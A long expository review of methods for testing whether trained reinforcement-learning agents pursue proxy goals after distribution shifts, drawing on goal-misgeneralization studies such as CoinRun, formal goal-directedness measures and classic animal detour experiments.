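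If an agent pursues one proxy goal, that goal should predict its behaviour after unrelated changes to its environment. For example, if Langosco and colleagues' coin-collecting agent has the goal of reaching the end of the level, it should still run there when the walls are a different colour or the level is longer. If it has instead learned many separate responses, each change may disrupt a different one, and no single goal will predict all the results.

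*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright that shows how to identify the proxy. Freshwater plankton change their depth over the day. Wright says that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and that experimenters can establish this with artificial lamps. Okasha adds that the plankton probably benefit from something correlated with light, such as avoiding predators. A lamp separates light from its correlates, as a distribution shift separates a proxy goal from the intended one. If the plankton also respond as predicted to shade and cloudy water, the goal of constant light explains all three results with one variable, but the rule "they sink when it gets brighter" might explain them too.

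### Four agents in one room

A small gridworld, which is a simulated room divided into squares, shows what some of these tests can distinguish. The room is seven squares wide and five high, with a charging point in the top right corner. An agent starts in the third square of the bottom row with a nearly empty battery. Consider four agents that all take the same eight steps in this room, four to the right and then four up:

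- The "go right" responder moves right if it can. Otherwise it moves up if it can, and if both ways are blocked it stays where it is.
- The route memoriser makes the eight moves in order and then stops. If a wall prevents a move, it stays where it is for that step.
- The reactive policy is a neural network trained on thousands of rooms of this size, with walls and starting squares in many different places but the charger always in the same corner and the battery always low. It chooses each move from what it sees, without working out what would follow.
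- The planner has an accurate map. At each step it calculates the shortest route to the top right corner, going right first if several routes are equally short. It wants to reach the corner only in order to charge its battery.

In the blocked-corridor test, experimenters wall off the square directly below the corner, so the right-hand column no longer leads to the charger. In the displaced-start test, they start the agent two squares further left. In the moved-corner test, they move the right-hand wall and the charger two squares outwards. In the last test, they make the outcome worthless by filling the agent's battery in another room before returning the agent to its usual start.

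| Test | "Go right" responder | Route memoriser | Reactive policy | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked corridor | Stuck below the block | Stuck below the block | Goes round | Goes round |
| Displaced start | Reaches the corner | Stops two squares short | Reaches the corner | Reaches the corner |
| Moved corner | Reaches the new corner | Stops at the old place | Could go to either place | Reaches the new corner |
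| Worthless outcome | Goes to the corner | Goes to the corner | Goes if it ignores the battery | Stays at the start |

The blocked corridor distinguishes the responder and the memoriser from the reactive policy and the planner, but it doesn't distinguish between the two agents in each pair. The displaced start distinguishes only the memoriser from the other three.

Moving the corner separates the memoriser from the responder and the planner, but not the responder from the planner, because going right and then up leads to the top right corner of any empty room. Someone who ran only the displaced-start and moved-corner tests would have no reason to prefer the planner's goal to the rule "right, otherwise up". The worthless-outcome test separates the planner from both the responder and the memoriser.

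None of the four tests is certain to distinguish the reactive policy from the planner. When the corner moves, the network's behaviour depends on whether it learned to approach the charger, the corner or a particular square. In training, all three were always in the same place. The battery level never varied either, so training doesn't determine how the network will respond to a full battery.

The ascribed goal has to be just as specific. If the planner's goal were the square where the corner used to be, it would still go there after the wall moved. If it valued the corner for its own sake, it would go to the corner even with a full battery, and the devaluation test would be evidence only against the goal of charging.

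### The obstacle must be new in kind

The reactive policy gets round the blocked square because it met thousands of walls in training. The description "it goes round walls" already predicts this, even if no training room had a wall in exactly that place. So in a detour test, ascribing a goal predicts more than such a description only if the obstacle is of a new kind, where the responses the agent learned for familiar obstacles fail but another available action would succeed.

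A door that opens only when the agent presses a button on the far side of the room would be such an obstacle, provided the training rooms had no buttons. If the door is the only way to the charger, the agent can't get there by going round walls. It has to walk away from the charger, press the button and come back.

The devaluation also has to be new to the agent. If designers had included full batteries in training and rewarded the agent for staying put when it had one, the reactive policy could have learned to stay whenever its battery was full. Its behaviour in the last test would then be another familiar response, and an observer who saw only that test couldn't tell it apart from the planner.

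Whether an obstacle counts as new also depends on the extrapolation description. A door stops the agent as a wall does, but it can open. After the agent succeeds, someone could always find a description broad enough to cover the success, such as "it deals with barriers". Anyone proposing an extrapolation description therefore has to state beforehand which features matter and what response they will produce at the door. "It deals with barriers" doesn't predict that the agent will look for a button, unless it includes so much about finding ways past barriers that it amounts to ascribing a goal.

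### Ability and belief

The planner passes all four tests because its map is accurate and it can carry out its plans. If it had an old map that didn't show the blocked square, it would plan a route through that square and press against it indefinitely, like the filings against the card, even though its goal would be the same. Bennett points out that desires explain behaviour only in combination with beliefs, and abilities are needed too. A failed prediction alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent lacks the goal, the ability or the right belief.

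An agent can lack the ability to reach a goal even when it is clearly trying. Russell's dung beetle pushes its ball backwards with its long hind legs. After losing its hind and middle legs, it still pushes with the stumps and the end of its abdomen. But if it loses only its front legs, it is helpless. Losing the front legs seems to have removed the beetle's ability rather than its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but overcorrects, swinging further from side to side until it misses. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as he lifts a glass to his mouth, until he spills the water.

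It is therefore reasonable to allow for imperfect ability, but an observer who adjusts the assumed ability after seeing the behaviour can explain almost anything. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. A mouse stands in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. They measure how well the mouse's choices fit the assumption that it is trying to get the cheese, and they allow for every level of competence so that imperfect agents can also count as goal-directed. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time fits best at a middling level of competence, and one that always does so fits best at the highest. Even a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always gets it, though the researchers point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

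This makes sense for measuring how closely past behaviour is related to an outcome. But if an observer can choose the competence after watching the mouse, any overall success rate from 0 to 100% fits. The goal then rules out only a difference in success rate between the two sides, such as a mouse that always goes left would show. To get a prediction, the observer must estimate competence from earlier trials. If the mouse got the cheese in 80% of those, the goal predicts about 80% in similar new trials, and a long run at 50% would be evidence against it.

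Experimenters can also change the situation without making the task harder. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model a complete map of a grid and told it to reach a marked square. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more cluttered, so failure in a harder grid would have been weak evidence about its goal. They then rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes leave the length of the shortest route and the density of obstacles as they were, and they made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance. If it had done much worse, lack of ability would have been a poor excuse. (Researchers have also built measures that adjust for ability in language models.)

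The complete map showed every square, which made it harder, though still possible, to blame false beliefs. In another test, Arghal and colleagues put a key in grids that had no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of its attempts, and three quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key. The goal of reaching the marked square doesn't predict this unless we also assume that the model believed the key might be useful. Without independent evidence for that belief, the assumption only reconciles the goal with the result after the fact.

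The need for novelty makes these problems worse. An agent that has never encountered a button may not know that it opens the door, or may be unable to press it, and these explanations for failure become more plausible as the obstacle becomes more unusual. To address this, experimenters could first let the agent learn to open doors with buttons in rooms that have no charger, and check that it can do so reliably whether its battery is low or full. Then they could put a closed door between the agent and the charger, with the button at the other end of the room.

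Both descriptions may use what the agent did in the earlier rooms. If the agent has learned to press buttons whenever it sees a closed door, it should press this one however full its battery is. If it wants to charge, and cares about doors only for that reason, it should press the button when its battery is low but not when it is full. If it stands at the door with a low battery and never goes back to the button, the observer can't easily explain this by saying that it didn't know how the button worked.

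## How can the two descriptions be scored against each other?

An agent rarely does exactly what a description predicts. It might return to the button in most trials but stay at the door in a few, and the observer then has to decide how much the successes and failures count. One solution is to have each description assign a probability to every action the agent could take. The better description is the one that assigned higher probabilities to the actions the agent took.

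Suppose an agent makes two moves. Their probabilities were 0.8 and 0.5 under a goal ascription, and 0.4 and 0.25 under an extrapolation description. Multiplying them gives the pair a probability of 0.4 under the goal ascription and 0.1 under the extrapolation description. By Bayes' rule, an observer who thought the two descriptions equally likely beforehand should now favour the goal ascription by 4 to 1.

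These products become tiny over long episodes, so researchers usually add logarithms instead. A description's negative log likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to everything the agent did, so lower is better. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the example, the goal description's score is lower by ln 4, or about 1.4 nats.

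### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built a test to compare the two descriptions. Describing a system as a device means saying how it maps inputs to outputs, while describing it as an agent means saying what it optimises. Either description can fit the same system. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe as "if it is too cold, start heating" and as "keep the temperature near the setting". A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

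The observer usually doesn't know which goal or which mapping to test, so each side of the comparison is a mixture, a weighted average of the predictions of many candidates. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent mixture has four candidate goals, one for each balloon. Under each goal, the triangle takes a best step towards that balloon with some fixed probability, and the mixture averages over all values of that probability. In the device mixture, the next move depends only on the last move and on what lies directly ahead, which is a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 24 possible contexts and more than 10^14 rules that assign a single move to each context.

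Suppose the triangle is already facing down an empty corridor, with the red balloon ahead and the other balloons behind, and takes ten steps towards the red balloon without reaching it. The device side starts by giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. Each time the triangle repeats its move in the same context, that move becomes more probable, so the successive predictions are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and so on up to 10/13. Their product is 1/286. If the goal is to reach the red balloon, the predictions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, and their product is 1/11. Red was only one of four possible goals, so the agent side gives the path a probability of about 1/44. The odds are therefore 6.5 to 1 in favour of the agent side.

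The agent description wins partly because the observer considered so few goals. If the observer had considered 400 goals and only one fitted the path, the path would have a probability of about 1/4,400 under the agent description, and the device description would win by 15 to 1.

In the experiments, the triangle followed paths that the researchers chose. When it ran in circles, the device description scored much better than the agent description, 18.0 to 37.5 (lower is better). When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description scored better, 11.3 to 18.2, or odds of about 940 to 1. The agent description also scored better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away.

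On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device side scored 64.5. The agent side scored 92.1 if the triangle had to keep a single goal throughout, but 30.3 if it could change goals at a small penalty in probability. Allowing changes of goal is reasonable, since people change their minds too, but here it reversed the result. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on such assumptions, and regard it as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

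### A formal test for goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues used this method to make their definition of goal misgeneralization precise. Let τ be the agent's path through the new environment. The two mixtures give it the probabilities

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions R,

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices d,

where η is the weight each candidate has beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward after the shift and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average over its paths. If the reward is low but p_dev is higher, the method classifies the failure as one of capability.

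The test of the definition used four kinds of path on a 20-by-20 grid. The scores below are negative log likelihoods, and the last column gives the resulting probability that the path came from an agent.

| Path | Agent side | Device side | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
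| Random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row represents goal misgeneralization. The agent description leads by 15.9 nats, and e^15.9 is about 8 million, so an observer who started at even odds should favour it by 8 million to 1. The third row represents a capability failure, and its probability of 0.0674 means odds of about 14 to 1 against the agent description.

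These odds depend heavily on what information the devices were given. The agent side's input includes the square the agent is on, while a device's input is only its last move and whether the square in front of it is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. The rule "go up to the fourth row, then right to the twelfth column" would predict many of the routes to the old place without mentioning a goal, but no device in the mixture can implement it, because the devices' inputs don't identify the row.

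Giving the devices their position as input would not be enough to fix this. If the device side had a separate entry for each of the 400 squares, it would start by giving every move a probability of 1/4 on each square. A shortest route never visits a square twice, so the device side would never use what it had learned and would do no better than guessing. A serious rival has to use the agent's moves on some squares to predict its moves on squares it hasn't visited, as the rule about rows and columns does.

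Langosco and colleagues scripted the second kind of path to resemble what their trained maze agents had done, by computing the shortest route to the old place. None of the paths came from a trained network. The result therefore shows that the method detects the pursuit of a goal in paths built to pursue one. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that useful prior weights for objectives are hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

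### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose has a simpler rival, an agent that chooses among its actions at random. They start from a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every average utility the agent could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This is the maximum entropy policy for that level. It represents what to expect from an agent that pursues U with that much competence, if we assume nothing else about it. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

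MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( ln π*(a | o) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the agent's actual policy, and the maximum is over the maximum entropy policies π*. The sum is over the agent's decisions. At each decision, the agent observes o and takes action a from n available actions. E_π is the average over what happens when the agent follows π.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and takes the one that leads to the goal 90% of the time. The maximum entropy policy that fits it best also takes that action with probability 0.9. The average log probability this policy assigns to the agent's choices is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.33, compared with ln 0.5, or −0.69, for a coin toss. The agent's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats, which equals ln 2 minus the entropy of its choice. Ten such decisions would yield 3.7 nats, or odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of the goal over random choice. An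 agent that always took the action would score 0.69 per decision, and one that chose at random would score 0.

The score also depends on how easy the goal is to reach. In a small gridworld, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to a strip along two edges. The score of an ideal policy fell as the goal grew, because more policies would have done well on it without aiming for it.

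But random choice is easy to beat. The four agents in the seven-by-five room all took the same eight-step route to the charger, one of the 70 shortest routes. If the goal is to be in the corner after eight steps, the maximum entropy policy that always succeeds gives each of these routes a probability of 1/70, while random movement gives each 1/65,536. All four agents therefore score ln(65,536/70), or 6.8 nats. The planner scores the same as the route memoriser because they behaved identically in the room where we measured them.

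MacDermott and colleagues recognize that the measure shows only how well a utility function U predicts behaviour on the distribution used to measure it. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals, which keep predicting well after a shift, from spurious ones, which only happened to fit, but leave this to future work. They also warn that the score depends on which outcomes U may refer to. If these include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, which is the triviality problem again.

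Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare three ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The third does the same with rewards on only a few states or transitions, which should favour policies that look further ahead. A policy's goal-directedness is how many times more likely it is under a more goal-directed method than under a less goal-directed one. They estimate this ratio by training a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If the classifier assigns 90% probability to the more goal-directed method, the ratio is 9.

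In toy environments, the best clue was how often a policy chose to stay in the same state. Goal-directed policies did this less. Xu and Rivera also applied the idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They fine-tuned some copies on every token of their training texts and others on only one or ten tokens. A classifier could tell these copies apart using their internal activations, even on a different set of maths problems. It detects a difference in how the copies were trained, but doesn't identify a goal or predict an action. Xu and Rivera note that random policies are a very poor baseline for highly coherent ones, and suggest comparing policies through a series of intermediate baselines.

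### How specific is the goal?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score can be objective. One reason is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might or might not want cheese it can't eat until tomorrow. It is hard to tell whether an agent is pursuing one goal or the same goal with a further condition added. The paper concludes that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

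These distinctions matter for prediction only when they lead to different forecasts. If every maze contains one piece of cheddar, "it wants cheddar" and "it wants cheese" predict the same moves. If an experimenter puts brie in one arm of the maze and nothing in the other, the two descriptions predict different moves, and an observer who hasn't said which one they mean hasn't made a prediction. Goals can still be tested despite the objection, as long as the observer specifies the goal as finely as the test requires.

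An observer can't use the score to make this choice. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate variable, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the target. They present this as an advantage, because an observer looking for long-term goals can find evidence of them in the short term. But if the cheese is always in the corner of the training mazes, the agent gets it only by ending up in the corner, so its score for where it ends up is at least as high as its score for getting cheese. A high score in training therefore can't show that the agent has learned the intended goal instead of the proxy.

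Rajcic and Søgaard also raise the problem of outcomes that an agent can't affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random is behaving optimally. The same is true of a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and of a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. Counting these as goal-directed behaviour would be absurd.

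MacDermott and colleagues can answer with their Proposition 3.3, which states that an agent scores zero for any utility function its decisions can't influence. If every policy achieves the same utility, the most random policy that achieves it is random choice, so subtracting the baseline leaves zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether this covers the black hole depends on how one models the mouse's choices. They add that a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal, because every possible behaviour would score zero. MacDermott and colleagues likewise say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. Zero still seems right as a measure of prediction, because if no route leads to cheese, even a strong desire for it doesn't help us predict which way the mouse will go.

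Rajcic and Søgaard would rather run agents in realistic simulations and observe how they behave, without first ascribing a goal to them. This is sensible for the situations simulated, but a deployer still needs some way to extend the results to other situations.

### What past behaviour leaves open

Even a correct and fully specified goal may not determine what an agent will do. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much such a goal leaves undetermined in their example of the medical system that chooses between two treatments. All the new patients also take a separate drug, which gives them a blood pressure that 40% of the earlier patients already had. Among that 40%, the second treatment always succeeded and the first succeeded half the time. No one has observed how the other 60% would respond to either treatment if the drug changed their blood pressure.

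In the new population, the system's predicted success rate might therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% for the second treatment and from 20% to 80% for the first. The predicted rate for the second treatment could be up to 80 percentage points higher than for the first, or up to 40 points lower.

The range would be much narrower if the new situation were more like the old one. Suppose 90% of the earlier patients had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them. The system would then expect the second treatment to succeed in at least 90% of the new patients and the first in at most 55%, so the goal would predict that it chooses the second. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing a system in several environments gives tighter bounds. But if the system knows only that some part of its environment has changed, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

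A proxy goal widens the range further. Suppose the system maximizes its own notion of health, and the observer knows only that patients who are healthy by the official measure are at least 90% likely to be healthy by the system's. The second treatment could then seem up to 82 points better or 64 points worse. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, they again can't rule anything out from past behaviour.

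These are worst cases because they cover every model of the world that fits the system's past behaviour, including models that a real network would be unlikely to learn. They also don't favour extrapolation descriptions over goals. A rule such as "it prescribes whatever it usually prescribed for this blood pressure" makes a definite prediction about the new patients, but only by assuming how the system's behaviour extends to them. Experiments are needed to show which of these assumptions hold for trained networks.

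### From fit to prediction

A high score on these measures doesn't show that ascribing a goal predicts more than describing how the learned function extrapolates, because the measures score behaviour the observer has already seen. The agents-and-devices method is a partial exception, because it predicts each step of a path from the steps before it. But in the formal definition of goal misgeneralization, the path comes from the environment after the shift, so the method can classify a failure once someone has observed it but doesn't forecast it.

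Langosco and colleagues also give a formula for working out which goal an observed path supports. Each goal's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability of the path under that goal. An observer could apply this to the agent's behaviour in training and use the resulting weights to predict what it will do later. But if the cheese was always in the corner during training, each training path has the same probability under "reach the corner" as under "reach the cheese", so an observer who started at even odds between the two goals would stay at even odds however many training episodes they saw.

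The alternatives compared with goals are also weak. MEG compares a goal with random choice, and the devices in the grid observe very little. Brown and Young set a harder test by using their fitted scores to predict choices left out of the fitting, but those choices were also between the same objects.

A fairer comparison could use the simulated mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. None of these papers carries out this proposal. Researchers would first move the cheese in a small set of mazes and record where the mouse goes. They could base both descriptions on these results and on the mouse's behaviour in training. They would save other changes, such as larger mazes or one-way doors, for the final test and fix all the predictions before running it.

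The goal model would state an outcome, such as reaching the top-right corner. It would estimate the mouse's competence from the earlier mazes, work out the best route in each new maze, and give a probability for each choice along the way. It would have at least two rivals:

- A feature rule, such as "at each junction, take the opening that points most nearly towards the top right", with probabilities also estimated from the earlier mazes.
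- An imitator, which is a second network trained to predict the mouse's moves from the same observations in the same earlier mazes. Two networks can fit the same examples and still extend them differently, so the researchers should train several and average their predictions.

The imitator is a demanding baseline because it shows how a network extends this behaviour to new inputs without anyone specifying which features or outcomes matter. It might itself learn to pursue the corner. If it then predicted the mouse as well as the goal model did, the goal model would have no predictive advantage, though it would still be the shorter description. If the goal model beat the feature rule but not the imitator, it would be a good summary of how such networks generalize. Beating both would be a stronger result, because the goal model would then predict something that a network trained on the same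 behaviour did not.

Suppose the test includes 20 new junctions where the goal model gives the route to the corner a probability of 0.8 and the rival gives it 0.5. The mouse takes that route at 16 of them. The goal model gains ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 nats, on the rival at each of those 16 junctions and loses ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92 nats, at each of the other four. Its net gain is about 3.9 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 47 to 1 in its favour.

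A better rival could remove almost all of this advantage. If the rival gave the route a probability of 0.75, the goal model would gain only 0.14 nats, or odds of 1.15 to 1, on the same choices. The goal model can also do worse than the rival if it assigns too high a probability. If it left out the mouse's lapses and gave the route a probability of 0.99, the four misses would lower its score so much that the odds would favor the rival at 0.5 by about 112 to 1.

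The test also has to include junctions where the two descriptions give different probabilities, because neither gains on the other where they agree, however often they are right. The figure of 47 to 1 depends on the 20 choices being independent. If all the junctions are in one maze and the mouse tends to keep going the way it started, the 20 choices may provide little more evidence than one. Researchers should therefore spread the choices over many mazes, and over several separately trained mice if the claim is about how such agents generally behave.

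## Do trained agents still pursue the proxy when obstacles or surroundings change?

Psychologists ran detour tests on animals decades before anyone could run them on neural networks, and they disagreed about what the results showed.

### Rats at a blocked path

In the classic experiment reported in *"Insight" in Rats* (1930), Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik gave rats a short, a middle and a long route to food. The short and middle routes merged into a final stretch that the long route bypassed. The rats came to prefer the short route. When Tolman and Honzik blocked it before the junction, the rats went back and took the middle route. The experimenters then moved the block to the shared stretch, closing both the short and middle routes.

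Tolman and Honzik reported that after meeting this block, their rats mostly skipped the middle route and took the long one, as a rat should if it is trying to get to the food and knows how the routes connect. A rat that has only learned an order of preference should try the middle route next, as it did after earlier blocks.

This experiment is a good model for testing trained agents because each description implied a different, specific action before the test. But a rat that wanted the food just as much and didn't know the two routes joined would have taken the middle route. Other psychologists soon questioned the interpretation, and in 1937 Z. Y. Kuo published "Forced Movement or Insight?"

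In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish proposed that saying a rat expects food at a certain place means that, if it is hungry and finds its learned path blocked, it will take whichever other path points directly to that place. Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) describes the kind of maze they used. After four nights of practice in one maze, the rats entered a new one, where they typically tried the familiar path first, found it blocked, and had to choose another. In the original study, rats could take a shortcut to the food. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) also discusses follow-up studies that, to Kim's knowledge, no psychology textbook has mentioned.

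### The digger wasp

Philosophers often contrast such flexible animals with the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in as if to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. In a story made famous by Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection. The wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and she repeats this forty times in a row. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

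*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that one wasp repeated its inspection forty times. But Fabre also tested a second colony, where the wasps repeated the inspection only a few times before dragging the cricket straight into the burrow. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and she stopped after four, four and seven repeats. The popular version comes from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who left out the Peckhams' result even though his apparent source describes it immediately after Fabre's.

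Jane Brockmann's 1985 study is the most systematic one Keijzer found. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to up to 15 different positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, and ten broke out of the loop. Another five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

The rule "if the prey has moved, bring it back and inspect again" eventually failed to predict the behavior of about a third of the wasps. The goal of getting the prey into the burrow does not predict that twelve wasps would go back inside 15 times when they could have pulled the prey straight in. Neither description predicts how many times a wasp will repeat the inspection.

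The visits may also serve a purpose. Walter Teschner observed in 1959 that some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow and come out facing their prey. Such a wasp has to learn a new movement before she can skip the visit. Brockmann thought that re-entering was almost certainly an adaptation to prey getting stuck in the entrance. If so, a wasp that keeps going back inside may be pursuing the outcome in the only way she can.

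Teschner also watched a wasp whose burrow was on a steep slope. Six times the wasp failed to grab her caterpillar quickly enough after turning round. The seventh time she held it by the middle, dragged it above the opening, and braked it with her legs while she turned. This looks like a new means to the same outcome, and we would not expect it from a fixed routine, but it is a single observation.

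### The coin moves

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and touching the coin ended the episode.

For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the hazards. When they changed the image contrast instead, the result was a capability failure.

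Moving the coin showed that the intended goal described the agent poorly, but it didn't confirm a forecast that the agent would ignore the coin, since both goals fitted the training behaviour equally well. The proxy goal wasn't a complete description either. The agents touched the coin somewhat more often than the researchers calculated an agent that couldn't see it would by accident, so the coin seems to have had a slight effect on them. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it much more reliably.

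### A wall that the agent can walk through

"The end of the level" could mean several things, because in training the agent moved right, approached a tall wall and approached the coin at the same time. Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent is heading for the wall or simply moving right, and evidence from the agent's internals suggested that the wall might matter.

The agent consisted of an actor, which is the policy that chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which of the actor's choices the algorithm reinforces. After training, the actor can play without the critic.

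Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. They also calculated which parts of the image most affected the estimate, and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did. So the critic had apparently learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

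To test whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall or to move right, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent with the goal of reaching the wall should stay there, or come back if it went through by accident, whereas an agent with the goal of moving right should keep going. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall. If it had an independent 3% chance of stopping each time, there would be only about a 3% chance of never seeing it stop. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, but the agent kept going.

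Testing goals succeeded here. "Move right" and "move to the wall" fitted the earlier behaviour equally well but implied different actions in a new situation, and the result refuted one of them. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted wrongly. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a disagreement between critic and behaviour could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of each situation.

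But the surviving hypothesis, "move right", is barely a goal, because it names a direction rather than an outcome. It is very close to an extrapolation description such as "press right, and jump if something is in the way". That rule also predicts that the agent will walk through the wall in all 114 cases, so the experiment doesn't show that the goal predicts more than the rule. If anything, the goal more clearly about an outcome, reaching the wall, failed to predict the agent's behavior.

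The experiment also doesn't test whether the agent would take a detour. Making the wall permeable removed an obstacle, so the agent could carry on as before. William James's iron filings would also keep moving towards the magnet if someone removed the card covering it.

A detour test for this agent would need a level where moving right leads to a dead end and the only route to the far end starts by going back left. An agent that responds to obstacles by pressing right and jumping would get stuck, while one that pursues the right-hand end of the level should turn back. But if this agent got stuck, the cause might be a lack of ability. It was a feedforward network with no memory of earlier steps, so it might turn back and then head right again once the dead end was out of view.

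Langosco and colleagues also trained agents that could get around walls. Their simulated mouse reached the top-right corner of mazes, though it often had to move away from that corner first. But its training mazes were full of such walls, so it wasn't facing a new kind of obstacle.

The Animal-AI environment, a simulated arena based on experiments in animal psychology, includes detour tasks that could be adapted to test whether agents still pursue a proxy when an obstacle is in the way. Its designers reward agents for reaching food, so a standard detour task tests pursuit of the intended goal. To test for a proxy, researchers would have to train an agent with the food always next to some other object, then separate the two and put an obstacle in front of the object.

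### Breakout and Amidar

The permeable wall experiment tested a proxy goal. Four other research groups changed an agent's surroundings and measured whether it still achieved the intended goal. If the agent fails, the intended goal was a poor guide to its behaviour, but failure alone doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing a proxy or no goal at all.

In an early example, *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained agents on the standard version of Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a stack of bricks. They trained the agents with A3C, then a leading reinforcement learning method, and tested them on altered versions of the game without further training. In one version the paddle was a few pixels higher. In another, a wall stood in the middle of the screen, so the player had to aim around it to hit the bricks.

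They compared these agents with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns rules about how objects affect one another. To choose its actions, it picks a reward that seems reachable and works backwards to the moves that would produce it. With the raised paddle, it scored 41.4 on average, while A3C scored 0.6 from images alone and 11.1 with added information about the objects. With the wall, the Schema Network scored 35.2, and the two kinds of A3C agent scored 9.6 and 8.0.

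Ascribing a goal to the Schema Network gave the right prediction in advance. Kansky and colleagues had designed it to plan towards rewards, and the altered games followed the same rules as the original, so in theory it could play them by planning. The result is still useful because it shows that a system that really works towards an outcome can pass tests of this kind.

The A3C results are harder to interpret. After reporting the scores, the researchers explain that the policy A3C had learned for the standard game no longer applied, but this predicts only that the scores will be poor. They also give no A3C scores for the standard game under the same conditions, so we can't tell how much the changes lowered them. The agents had trained on only 200,000 frames, and their scores with the raised paddle varied enormously, so some of them may never have played well.

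In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) made smaller changes to a game that an agent had clearly learned. In the game, Amidar, a player moves around a grid of lines and earns reward for each line segment it covers for the first time, while avoiding five enemies. The researchers built a copy of the game in which they could alter one thing at a time. In their main example, they filled in one segment before the agent started. This left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but it earned about a tenth of its usual reward.

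The agent did worst when one to four segments were filled in or the player started in an unfamiliar place. It mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had covered one segment. The altered games were still playable, since agents trained on them from the start earned 77% of the ordinary agent's usual reward with filled segments and 90% with unfamiliar starting places.

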